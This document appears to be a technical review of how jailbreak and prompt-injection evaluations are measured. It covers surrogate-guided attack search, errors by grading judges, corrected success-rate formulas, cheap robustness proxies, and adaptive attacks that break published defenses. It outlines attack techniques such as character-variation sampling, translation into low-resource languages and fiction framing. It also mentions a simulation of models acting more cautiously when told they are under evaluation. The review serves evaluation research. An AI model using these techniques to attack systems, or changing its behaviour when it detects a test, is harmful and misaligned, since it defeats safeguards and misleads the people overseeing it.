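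A surrogate that ranks most candidates correctly can still mislead a search if it gives a few bad ones the highest scores. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an exact calculated example in which the output the surrogate scores highest is bad but rare. A random output has an average true score of 0.31. Picking the output with the highest surrogate score from larger and larger sets first raises that average to 0.68, then lowers it toward 0.10. The average falls because larger sets are more likely to include the bad output. If it appeared once in every 1,000 outputs, a set of 10 would contain it 1% of the time and a set of 4,096 would 98% of the time.

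### Wasted queries, missed weaknesses and false claims

A surrogate's mistakes can harm an attack search or a red-teaming campaign in three ways. The mildest is that the search wastes queries on candidates the surrogate overrates. In the example with 100 candidates and equal spreads, random choice needs five queries per success, the noisy surrogate about 2.7 and a perfect one about 2.2. The errors add less than half a query per success, much less than the surrogate saves. The waste is more serious when the surrogate overrates a whole family of attacks and the search keeps returning to it.

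Missed weaknesses are working attacks that the search never sends. Ma and Zhao use a standard identity to divide the loss from choosing the champion into three parts:

f(x*) − f(x̂) = [f(x*) − g(x*)] + [g(x*) − g(x̂)] + [g(x̂) − f(x̂)]

The loss from choosing the champion instead of the best candidate is the sum of three terms. They are the amount by which the surrogate underrates the best candidate, the best candidate's predicted score minus the champion's (which is never positive), and the amount by which the surrogate overrates the champion. In the earlier table of ten invented candidates, choosing A instead of B loses 6 − 20 + 60 = 46 points. The loss comes mainly from overrating A, so testing A would reveal the problem. Testing A would not reveal that another candidate was underrated.

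Suppose 2% of candidates always work and the rest never do, but the surrogate ranks the working ones near the bottom of every pool. A search that sends the target only the top-ranked candidate from each of 100 pools will find nothing, while 100 random candidates would include at least one working attack 87% of the time. This matters more to a developer than to an attacker, who may need only one jailbreak. A developer who finds none might conclude that the target is safe.

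A similar problem occurs in mathematical problem-solving. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), learned models guided older language models toward promising solutions. Guided search beat unguided sampling when the number of samples was small but fell behind as it grew. One likely reason is that the guides discarded solutions that would have been correct.

False claims of success arise when someone reports the surrogate's predictions as results. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found a similar practice in management research, where 53 of 55 papers used predictive models to estimate the benefits of decisions that their authors had never tried. They then simulated assigning refugees to cities, with outcomes set so that no method could beat random assignment. The standard approach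 still produced estimated employment gains of about 60%.

Bastani and colleagues also show that this can happen when the model is accurate and well calibrated on past data, and when a second model, trained on separate data, evaluates the first one's choices. The two models can share a bias that shows up only in the cases the first one selects. A high score from a second surrogate of the same kind is therefore weak evidence that the first surrogate's top-scoring attack works.

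If a sound grader confirms every reported success on the real target, the surrogate's mistakes cannot lead to false claims of success. The search can still waste queries and miss weaknesses, because the grader checks only the candidates that the search sends.

The optimizer's curse also inflates measured success rates, so a reported rate needs more care than a single success. Suppose a search tries each of 100 candidates ten times, and each candidate truly works 20% of the time. The highest count will average about 5.5 successes in ten tries. Hu and Tang measured this kind of inflation in language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored best on a small test set. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on new questions when the test set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. A red team can avoid this inflation by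 testing the winning attack again and counting only the new tries.

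## When do grading errors overstate an attack's strength?

Retesting a winning attack removes the luck that helped it win. But the same judge usually grades the new tries, and it can repeat its mistakes. Let a be the judge's false positive rate and b its false negative rate. Applied to a whole attack instead of a single input, the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues becomes

observed ASR = (1 − b) × true ASR + a × (1 − true ASR)

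where both rates are shares of attempts. The judge overstates the attack when its false successes outnumber the real ones it misses, which happens when

true ASR < a / (a + b)

Grading errors overstate an attack's success rate when more failures are marked as jailbreaks than jailbreaks are marked as failures. Timm and colleagues' graders mark 2.3% of failures as jailbreaks and miss 23.6% of jailbreaks, so they would overstate any attack that works on fewer than about 9% of attempts. An attack that works 1% of the time would score 3%, while one that works 50% of the time would score only 39%. The risk of overstatement is therefore greatest for well-defended targets, where almost every attempt fails. In a random sample of 100 responses from GPT-5.5, the graders marked two as jailbreaks, and the human labels show that both were failures.

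### False successes over many attempts

Under a per-request ASR, a single false success is enough to count a request as broken. If all K attempts really fail and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − a)^K

When a is 2.3%, this chance is 21% after 10 attempts, 50% after 30 and about 90% after 100. The 95% confidence interval for a is 1.1% to 4.4%, which gives a chance of 67% to 99% after 100 attempts.

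When real successes are rare, they have little effect on the measured success rate. If each attempt truly works 0.1% of the time, 100 attempts would break 9.5% of requests, but a judge with these error rates would mark about 91% as broken.

A judge's errors are rarely independent, though. It may often misread responses to some requests but never to others. If the false positive rate a were 4.6% for half the requests and zero for the rest, the average would still be 2.3%, but 100 attempts would produce false successes on about 50% of requests instead of 90%. At the extreme, a judge that always misread responses to 2.3% of requests and never misread the others would produce false successes on 2.3% of requests, however many attempts the attacker made. For a given average, uneven error rates always reduce the share of requests with a false success. But if an attack makes the target write strange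 text, the judge's false positive rate may be much higher than the one measured on ordinary responses.

Timm and colleagues largely avoid inflated results from grading errors because they call a jailbreak universal only if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a subject area. If grading errors are independent, a candidate jailbreak that never works would pass even their eight-request screening only about once in 55,000 tries.

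Missed successes matter more under this rule. By the formula, an attack must work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, the graders missed a third of the real jailbreaks, so even an attack that always worked would score only 67% on average. This may be part of the reason the random search found no universal biology jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5. But ten expert-built biology jailbreaks passed on the older Grok 4.3, so the graders must miss a smaller share of successes for some attacks.

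### Checks against human labels

Gao tested four open judges on 596 responses from HarmBench, each labeled by three people. About 270 of the responses, or 45%, were harmful. Grading with HarmBench's own classifier, a model trained for this task, would have given a rate of 53%. Three small general-purpose language models, given a short grading instruction, would have given rates of 36%, 8% and 3%. Gao did not tune the instruction, so a better one might reduce misses.

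Successes were much rarer in Wan and colleagues' data. One of the researchers labeled 1,040 responses to the GCG attack and counted 48 successes. Eight automatic graders agreed with one another on 928 of the responses and disagreed on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 successes. A simple check for refusal phrases found 41 of the successes but also wrongly counted 27 failed attacks as successes, so its precision was only 60% even though its false positive rate was less than 3%.

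*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compares a judge with two safety experts on 270 responses. The judge missed 26 violations and wrongly flagged 10 responses. The paper's listed error rates of 9.6% and 3.7% are shares of all 270 responses. The judge's reported precision of 94.4% implies about 168 correct flags, so the judge missed about 13% of the real violations and wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless responses.

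Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six graders on two labeled datasets. JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, performed best, agreeing with the human labels on 92% of the 400 responses in one dataset and 95% of the 330 in the other. JADES and the first dataset come from the same research group, but the second dataset comes from the developers of a rival grader, so JADES's high agreement isn't limited to its own group's data.

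The second dataset leaves out refusals, and 78% of its responses are failures. A grader that labeled every response a failure would therefore be 78% accurate. The JailbreakBench grader was 85.5% accurate, but only 65% of the responses it labeled successes were actually successes.

The table gives error rates in percent, most calculated from published counts. The fourth column gives a / (a + b), the true success rate below which the judge overstates an attack's strength.

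| Source | Judge | a | b | Overstates below | True share of successes | Share reported by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | Three graders combined | 2.3 | 24 | 9 | 41 | 33 |
| Gao | HarmBench classifier | 16 | 2.6 | 86 | 45 | 53 |
| Gao | Phi-3.5-mini | 13 | 35 | 26 | 45 | 36 |
| Gao | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9 | 83 | 1 | 45 | 8 |
| Wan and colleagues | Refusal-phrase check | 2.7 | 15 | 16 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
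| Wan and colleagues | HarmBench classifier | 0.6 | 44 | 1 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | Language model | 13 | 13 | 50 | 72 | 66 |
| Mu, second dataset | JADES | 3.9 | 8 | 32 | 22 | 23 |
| Mu, second dataset | JailbreakBench grader | 12 | 25 | 32 | 22 | 26 |

The HarmBench classifier made opposite errors in two tests. It missed almost nothing in Gao's test but flagged 16% of the harmless responses, while in Wan and colleagues' test it flagged almost no harmless responses but missed 44% of the successful attacks. Many of those misses were fake news and fake reviews, which the classifier often did not count as harmful. Gao, by contrast, used the dataset that HarmBench's developers had built to validate the classifier. A judge's error rates can therefore differ greatly from one set of responses to another.

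### Responses that a judge has already flagged

The worst results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), where Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues compared four judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels. They ran five attacks on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 requests from HarmBench. For the main test, they sampled equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses from each attack-model pair, so random guessing would score 50%.

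Three of the judges had overall accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59%. On unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier scored 45% for responses from Llama 3.1 and up to 58% for those from the larger Gemma model. Moving the threshold between success and failure would not have helped much. On Llama 3.1, a judge called JailJudge gave a harmful response a higher score than a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

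The published counts contain mistakes. One passage gives 6,442 labels, but the researchers made 2,370 themselves and obtained 4,272 through a labeling service, for a total of 6,642. Another passage lists 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. The labelers used a five-point scale on which levels 3 to 5 count as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues report that each level had fewer responses than the one below it. In that case, the top three levels can hold at most 60% of the responses, so the harmful share must be 22%.

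Schwinn and colleagues first graded every response with StrongREJECT, a judge that scores how harmful a response is, and then labeled only the responses it had flagged, rightly or wrongly. Without this filter, people would have spent most of their time reading plain refusals, because one of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request.

Testing a judge only on responses that StrongREJECT flagged removes the easy cases. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful, and StrongREJECT flags 90 of those along with 310 harmless ones. A second judge catches 75% of the harmful responses, wrongly flags half of the 310, and correctly labels all the remaining harmless responses. Its accuracy is 98% on all 10,000 responses, but about 63% on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses that StrongREJECT flagged.

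But plain refusals never count toward an attack's success. Despite its 98% accuracy, this second judge would report 230 successes, of which only 75 are real. Every success in a reported ASR is a response that a judge flagged, so how far the ASR can be trusted depends on how often those flags are correct.

The selection also makes the other judges look worse. Every harmless response in the sample is one that StrongREJECT got wrong, so judges with similar weaknesses will do especially badly. Nobody labeled the responses that StrongREJECT rejected, so the data cannot show how many real successes it missed.

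The HarmBench classifier was 90% accurate in Gao's test and 88% accurate in Mu's first test, which includes refusals. Studies define success differently. Schwinn and colleagues counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. Timm and colleagues required specific, actionable guidance, and all three of their graders had to judge a response successful. Requiring all three to agree keeps false positives low but misses more successful attacks.

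Timm and colleagues rechecked the human labels only in the 84 cases where people and graders had disagreed, which could only lower the graders' measured error rates. The false positive rate fell from 2.9% to 2.3% and the false negative rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. Responses that both the person and the graders had misjudged still counted as correctly graded.

### One judge, two attacks

Chouldechova and colleagues show that using the same judge for every attack, as researchers often do, can produce a measured difference where none exists. In their example, two targets each truly give harmful help half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first target, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

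Some attacks add strings of nonsense that can make the target ramble, and some judges mistake rambling for compliance. If such a judge grades two attacks that succeed equally often against the same target, the attack that causes more rambling will have a higher measured success rate.

Nguyen and colleagues found an extreme case when they tested eight attacks on three open models. One attack translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. Its success rate was 96%, the highest of the eight, when responses were graded by checking for refusal phrases. It was 2.7%, the lowest, when a language model with strict instructions graded them. On one target, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English.

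Another attack wrapped requests in science fiction. A fine-tuned classifier scored its success rate at 0%, while the language model scored it at 37%. The classifier scored the translation attack at 63%, so which attack looked stronger would have depended on the grader.

Grading errors can also distort comparisons between target models. By Wan and colleagues' human labels, GCG succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3, a difference small enough to be chance. Under the HarmBench classifier, the rates were 4.4% and 1.9%, which made Llama 3 look safer. Under OpenAI's moderation tool, they were 3.5% and 7.7%, which made it look more dangerous. The classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes on Llama 3. The moderation tool flagged 34 harmless responses from Llama 3, most of them refusals of requests about bombs or weapons. It processes the response without the request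 and apparently flagged these responses because of their subject.

Grading errors can also understate an attack's strength. Gao added harmless framing to harmful responses that the judges had correctly flagged, leaving the harmful text unchanged. At least one kind of framing reversed the verdicts of the three language model judges in 57% to 100% of cases, compared with 3% for the HarmBench classifier. An attack that makes a target apologize before it complies could therefore score far too low with some judges.

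A judge that is accurate overall can still be wrong about a single condition. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a study of how models represent refusals internally, checked a judge against two human raters. The judge agreed with them on 92 of 97 responses, and all five errors were false positives. But the judge's labels had given one control condition a 32% success rate, and the raters found far fewer successes there.

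### Sampling often or optimizing the score

An attack can benefit from false positives without using the judge in its search. Best-of-N randomly varies a request's characters over up to 10,000 attempts. The extra attempts don't change the judge's error rate, but they give it more chances to make a mistake. In one of Schwinn and colleagues' comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate (ASR) of the attacks shown, but the lowest after they multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision on that attack.

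An attack that uses the judge's scores to improve its inputs can raise the rate at which the judge marks failed attempts as successes, because the search moves toward inputs the judge scores highly. If that rate rose from 2% to 20%, the chance of at least one false success in ten independent attempts would rise from 18% to 89%.

The evidence for this second effect is weaker. JailJudge did worst (48%, slightly below chance) on responses from GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG that learns from a judge's scores, and best (64%) on responses from plain GCG. You would expect this if the attack had learned to confuse judges, but the comparison covers only one judge and one target. Schwinn and colleagues also found that responses did not become more harmful as the attacks progressed. However, they looked only at flagged responses, so an attack that produced harmful responses more often, without making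 each one worse, would give the same result.

Grading errors can overstate the strength of a search steered by a surrogate trained on the judge's grades. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates really work and the judge always mistakes the responses to 50 others for successes. A surrogate that predicted the judge perfectly would rank these 70 first. Every one the search tried would count as a success, but only 29% of the 70 would be real. If the misread responses share an obvious feature, such as a cheerful opening, the surrogate may learn to find them more easily than real successes, which would make the real share even lower.

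Optimizing a judge's score can still produce real harm. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), a correction based on human labels lowered the success rate of an attack trained on a judge's scores, especially against a more robust target. The attack still clearly outperformed the simpler method it was built on.

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) used different graders for training and testing. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write attacks for a range of goals, such as getting a target to produce malware. During training, a language model graded the target's responses against a written list of criteria for each goal. To test the model on new goals, they used detectors from garak, an open security-testing tool. These detectors rely on text patterns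 and other programmed rules.

| Test | Grader | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals used in training | Language model with written criteria | 34% | 85% |
| New goals | Programmed detectors | 21% | 29% |

The gain shrank from 51 percentage points to 8 when both the grader and the goals changed. Some of the original gain may have come from exploiting the first grader's errors, but these figures cannot show how much. Every model scored zero on some of the new goals because an earlier step had rewritten the goal and the detector was checking for something else. Another version of the attacker, trained against a different target, reached 38% on the new goals. Padmakumar and colleagues could separate the effects of the two changes by grading the same responses with both graders.

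The attacker was found exploiting its judge in only a few cases. In earlier experiments, an attacker trained on a single goal and rewarded directly by one garak detector exploited the detector more often and wrote simpler attacks. Training on many goals with different criteria probably reduced this exploitation, since a trick that meets one goal's criteria may fail another's.

### Remedies

Keeping the judge that guides a search out of the final grading can reduce this error, as the drop in ArrAttack's lead under GPT-4 suggests, but only if the new grader makes different mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the older attack that chooses the best of many responses, once with a separate scorer choosing and once with the final judge both choosing and grading. Using the separate scorer lowered the ASR only modestly. The drop may have been small because there was little inflation to remove,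 or because the scorer and the judge, which had the same kind of training, made the same mistakes.

Another remedy is to collect several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. In Schwinn and colleagues' sample, 22% of flagged responses were real successes. If the errors were independent, the chance that a request had at least one real success would be 22% with one flagged response, 71% with five and 95% with twelve. But a judge that wrongly flags one joking response to a request will probably flag others like it, in which case twelve flagged responses are no better evidence than one.

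Researchers can also correct the reported ASR for precision. Multiplying the two, as Schwinn and colleagues did in the comparison that demoted Best-of-N, makes sense when each request has one flagged response. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* uses a formula that allows for more:

corrected ASR = (1/B) × Σ [1 − (1 − p)^Kz]

where B is the number of requests, p is the judge's precision and Kz is the number of flagged responses for request z. Suppose p is 25%. An attack with one flagged response on each of 80 out of 100 requests gets a corrected ASR of 20% by either method. An attack with ten flagged responses on each of 60 requests gets 15% by simple multiplication and 57% by the formula. The choice of correction decides which attack comes out ahead, so Best-of-N's fall to last place holds only if it had few flagged responses per request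 or if its false positives came in clusters.

Both corrections go wrong if real successes are rarer than in the sample used to measure precision. The HarmBench classifier's precision was 83.5% in Gao's sample, where 45% of the responses were harmful. Against a target that gives harmful help 2% of the time, the same error rates would produce an observed attack success rate of 17.6% and a precision of 11%. Multiplying that observed rate by 83.5% would give 15%, more than seven times the true rate.

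Solving the first formula for the true rate avoids this problem:

true ASR = (observed ASR − a) / (1 − a − b)

With the right error rates, the formula returns exactly 2%. But if the classifier's false positive rate on this attack were 18% and the formula used 16%, the estimate would be 4.4%. When real successes are rare, a small mistake in the false positive rate can cause an error larger than the success rate being measured, so the error rates have to come from responses to the same attack on the same target. The formula also corrects for missed successes, which multiplying by precision does not. For Gao's Qwen2.5-7B judge, multiplying by precision leaves the reported rate at 8% when the true rate is 45%.

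A panel of judges is a weaker substitute for human labels than it may seem, because judges make many of the same errors. If three judges each wrongly flagged 10% of failed attacks and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together on only 0.1%. Schwinn and colleagues looked at responses that all but one of their judges had misjudged. If errors were independent, the remaining judge would have been right about as often as usual, but the three judges with overall accuracy of 51% to 59% were right on only 17% to 30% of these responses. A shared tendency to flag almost anything that isn't a refusal may explain part of this, but a majority vote would not fix that either. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong.

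Having people read the flagged responses avoids the errors that the judges share, and a red team can limit the work. To confirm a per-request ASR, a reader needs to find only one real success for each request that the attack supposedly broke. At a precision of 22%, that would mean reading four or five responses for a request that really was broken, but all the flagged responses for one that was not. People also make mistakes. When two people reviewed 80 of Gao's reframed responses, they disagreed on five. In two of those, a refusal at the start had misled one of the reviewers, as it had the judges.

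## Can cheap tests show which models are robust without running the full attacks?

A developer comparing 20 versions of a model may not have the compute to run a full set of attacks on each one. A robustness proxy is a test that takes little compute and estimates how often the full set would succeed.

### Plain requests

In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) compared three low-compute tests with a suite of six attacks, including GCG and PAIR. They ran the attacks on 33 open models, most with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Each model faced 727 inputs for each of 300 harmful requests, or about 7.2 million attempts across all the models. The attacks counted as successful on a request if any of its 727 inputs drew a response that two automatic classifiers both flagged as harmful.

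The simplest proxy sends each request unchanged and grades one response. The second, prefilling, writes a compliant opening for the response and lets the model continue. The third, an embedding-space attack, alters the numbers that represent the input inside the model, so it requires access to the weights. The full suite took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on an H100 GPU. The first two proxies took about one second each, and the third took about five. For all 300 requests, the suite takes 144 hours per model and the simplest proxy takes five minutes.

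Across model families, the success rate of plain requests had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the suite's per-request ASR. The other two proxies reached 0.79 and 0.90. Beyer and colleagues also report Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.83 for plain requests, so if there were no ties, the proxy and the suite disagreed on the order of about one pair in 12. A later workshop version gives a rank correlation of 0.97 instead of 0.94. The highest linear correlation, which measures how closely the results follow a straight line, changed from 0.87 to 0.86.

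The success rate of plain requests is a much worse predictor of the size of the ASR. Plain requests generally succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models where the attack suite succeeded on almost every request. Several versions of Llama 3 8B had plain-request success rates near zero, and the linear correlation with ASR across versions was only 0.62.

A test can rank models well and still predict poorly how much they will differ under attack. Suppose each of the 727 attempts on a request has the same independent chance of success as a plain request. If that chance is 0.1%, at least one attempt would succeed on 52% of requests. At 0.5%, that share would be 97%. A difference of 0.4 percentage points on the plain-request test would become 45 points under attack, while a further rise from 0.5% to 5% would add only three points.

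The spread of successes across requests matters too. Nguyen and colleagues point out that applying the formula for repeated attempts to an average success rate generally gives a different answer from applying it to each request. If a model always complies with the same 2% of requests and never with the rest, its ASR stays at 2% however many times the requests are repeated. If it instead has a 2% chance of complying with each request on any try, 727 independent tries per request would break nearly all of them. A tester who samples one response per request cannot tell these two models apart. *Escaping Alignment* also reports that success under repeated sampling does not follow a fixed power law, so a tester cannot safely extrapolate from a few attempts using one standard curve.

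Plain requests ranked models better than the other proxies only when Beyer and colleagues used at least 50 of them. With fewer, a fairly robust model often complies with none, so the test can't distinguish it from a much more robust one. A model that complies with 2% of plain requests has a 36% chance of complying with none in a test of 50, compared with 0.2% in a test of 300.

Fifty is therefore not a general minimum, and Beyer and colleagues expect more robust models to require more requests. At a true success rate of 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Larger samples also help distinguish models with similar compliance rates. If two models comply with 1% and 2% of requests, independent tests of 300 requests each will fail to show the first as safer about 20% of the time.

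### Shorter versions of the same test

Testers can also save money by choosing requests that best separate the models. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates an ability θ for each model. For safety tests, the usual formula for the probability that a model responds safely is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

where b is the difficulty of the request and a is how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. The information a response gives about θ is a²P(1 − P). With a = 2, a request that a model handles safely half the time is about 13 times as informative as one it handles safely 98% of the time. An adaptive test therefore picks each new request to match the current estimate of θ.

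*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted this formula to the responses of up to 192 models on eight benchmarks. On HarmBench and two other benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen requests produced rankings that correlated with the full rankings at 0.92 to 0.94. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that 17 random HarmBench requests ranked models as well as 17 adaptively chosen ones (0.92 and 0.90), so careful selection may not be why such short tests work.

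These short tests predict the result of a longer test of the same kind, but they do not show how the models would fare against stronger attacks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also warn that reproducing a benchmark does not show that it predicts safety in deployment. In their data, models with higher HarmBench scores tended to refuse more harmless requests, so a high rank can partly reflect a tendency to refuse anything that looks suspicious.

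### Predictions from similar models

If two models give similar answers, the ASR of one may be a good guide to the ASR of the other. Helm, Liu and Yang test this idea in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. They send the same small set of inputs, called probes, to every model and convert each response into an embedding. With m probes, the distance between models i and k is

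D = √((1/m) × Σ ‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²)

where xᵢ and xₖ are the embeddings of the two models' responses to a probe, and the sum runs over all m probes. A standard technique, multidimensional scaling, turns these distances into a map with eight dimensions. The method then predicts a new model's ASR from the known ASRs of models near it on the map.

The best predictions combined this estimate with the share of probes that succeeded on the new model. The observed share received an average weight of 17% with one probe, because a single result is weak evidence, and 84% with 50 probes.

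Helm and colleagues tested the method on 79 models. They randomly chose 50 for training and 29 for testing, and repeated this 200 times. They predicted each test model's per-attempt ASR on 2,622 fixed inputs. A response normally counted as a success if it lacked a refusal phrase. With five probes, a combination of the map, IRT and the observed share was off by an average of 10.8 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for IRT alone.

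The map helps mainly when there are few probes. Adding it to the observed share of successes reduced the average error by 5.2 points with five probes, 2.4 with ten and 0.3 with 50.

The method was better at finding the most vulnerable quarter of the models. Its average precision was 0.84 with 10 probes and 0.94 with 50, compared with about 0.25 for random guessing. Average precision is the share of flagged models that belong to that quarter, averaged over different cutoffs. With 50 probes, the method scored 0.86 among 100 versions of one small model that differed only in their system prompts (standing instructions from the developer).

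Because the splits were random, many test models had relatives in the training set, which makes this test easier than predicting results for an entirely new kind of model. Harmless probes also worked about as well as a typical category of harmful ones, which suggests that the map partly captures a model's general style. If someone removed a model's safety training without changing how it answers ordinary questions, harmless probes could place the altered model next to the original on the map and produce a misleadingly similar prediction.

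Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, propose a measure called Safety-Net that uses the model's internal probabilities. They add ten different endings to each harmful request and measure how much the likelihood of a reply starting with "Sure" varies. More variation is supposed to indicate a more robust model. A few older models broadly followed this pattern, but Pythia-7B was among the more vulnerable despite a fairly high score. Beetham and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and did not test predictions on held-out models. Their theorem gives only an upper limit on a model's safety margin, so a high limit does not guarantee a large margin.

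### How a proxy can fail

A developer can improve a proxy score without making a model harder to attack. For example, training a model to refuse plainly worded harmful requests can reduce its compliance with them to zero while disguised requests still work. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, argue that a focus on target metrics has already produced defenses that seemed effective until later evaluations exposed their flaws. Defending against one version of an attack can also improve the score while leaving other versions effective. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, for two families of attack, other settings succeeded on requests where the most successful setting had failed.

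A model might also behave more cautiously when it detects a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated this by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as careful as possible. A check for unusual response patterns caught at least 80% of cases where the extra caution applied to some requests, but only 35% of cases where it applied to all requests. Adding a comparison with the model's earlier results raised detection to 94% or more. The researchers did not test models trained to evade these checks.

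Choosing a model by its proxy score also introduces the optimizer's curse, in which the top scorer tends to look better than it is. Beyer and colleagues suggest using proxies to select a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. They tested this on Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a kind of safety training that disrupts the internal states associated with harmful output, and the proxies generally ranked the checkpoints well. But suppose 20 checkpoints all truly comply with 2% of plain requests, and a developer tests each on a separate set of 300. The best-looking checkpoint will comply with about two on average, a rate of 0.7%. Testing it on new requests would correct that estimate, but would not show whether the plain-request rate still tracks robustness to attacks.

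The relation between a cheap test and a stronger attack can also differ between models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of attempts that at least four of five judges confirmed as successful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
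| Fixed templates | 0.17 | 0.04 | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Adaptive tree search | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |

The persuasion test ranked the three models in the same order as the adaptive search but exaggerated the differences between them. Opus 4.8 looked seven times as vulnerable as Fable 5 under persuasion, but only 1.7 times as vulnerable under adaptive search. The fixed templates would have made both models look almost invulnerable.

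Fable 5.1 was less robust overall than the older Fable 5, so a developer could not have assumed that an earlier result still held. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which makes the size of the decline uncertain. An overall ranking can also hide specific weaknesses. Fable 5 was the most robust of the three models overall but the least robust on misinformation.

### Attacks that adapt to the defense

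Even a perfect proxy for a fixed attack suite would overestimate robustness if attackers could do better by changing their methods. Nasr and colleagues tested this possibility on 12 published defenses, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. They chose a promising attack for each defense, adapted it and gave it a large computing budget. They also checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they were not exploiting grading errors.

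Most of the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two defenses that help a model focus on the user's instructions, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but an adaptive search succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist prompt injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four filters that detect attacks, PIGuard did best, but attacks still succeeded against it 71% of the time.

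MELON is a defense that runs an AI agent twice and compares its actions. Automated search succeeded against it 76% of the time without knowledge of the defense and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its design. Automated search still missed some weaknesses, succeeding 69% of the time on a selected set of tests, while human participants collectively succeeded on all of them.

Nasr and colleagues also achieved a 100% success rate against circuit breakers, the kind of defense Beyer and colleagues used in their checkpoint experiment. The proxy may therefore have ranked the checkpoints correctly for six standard attacks without showing which, if any, would withstand an attack designed for circuit breakers.

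*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports the same problem in AI agents that read and act on web pages. Adaptive attacks compromised the two agents tested in about 92% of cases, averaged across the defenses. Success rates rose most where the original attack had been least effective. One defense, SnapGuard, had held the original attack to 15.9%, but no defense kept the adaptive attack below 69.8%. A tester who ranked the defenses by the original attack could have chosen SnapGuard for an advantage that mostly disappeared when the attacker adapted.

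These experiments show that attackers can break the defenses, but not how much it costs. Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not tightly limit computing, and two models could both have an ASR near 100% even if one took far more work to break. Timm and colleagues therefore estimate the cost of finding one universal jailbreak. They do not simply divide total spending by the number of jailbreaks found, because that would make a model with many near-copies of one jailbreak look cheaper to break than it is. Beyer and colleagues did not test whether their proxies predict this cost.

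### Which decisions can a cheap test support?

The evidence supports using plain requests for a first ranking of open models with similar safeguards, as long as the sample is large enough to produce some successes. It also supports using them to choose which models to test fully. At Beyer and colleagues' speeds, running the full suite on 20 models would take about 2,900 GPU-hours, while screening all 20 with plain requests and fully testing five would take about 720. A model with a new kind of defense should get the full test whatever its score on plain requests, because no past results show how that score relates to its robustness.

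A test that uses only plain requests can also justify rejecting a model, since a confirmed harmful answer to one is already a failure. But a good score does not show that the model is safe. If none of 300 randomly chosen plain requests succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is still about 1%. At that rate, 727 independent attempts per request would succeed on more than 99% of requests, even if each attempt worked no better than a plain request.

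## How do other fields stop a surrogate from misleading a search?

Engineers had to deal with misleading surrogates long before anyone used one to attack a language model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* (Jin, 2005) mentions airflow simulations that took more than ten hours for a single design. Simulations this slow are impractical for a search that needs thousands of evaluations, but a search that relies only on a surrogate is likely to end at a design the surrogate overrates. The remedies differ mainly in how they use the few true evaluations that engineers have time to run.

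### False optima and evolution control

Jin warns that a surrogate can fit its training data very well and still have false optima, which are optima of the surrogate but not of the true function. In an attack search, a false optimum could be an input that the surrogate scores above all similar inputs even though the target always refuses it.

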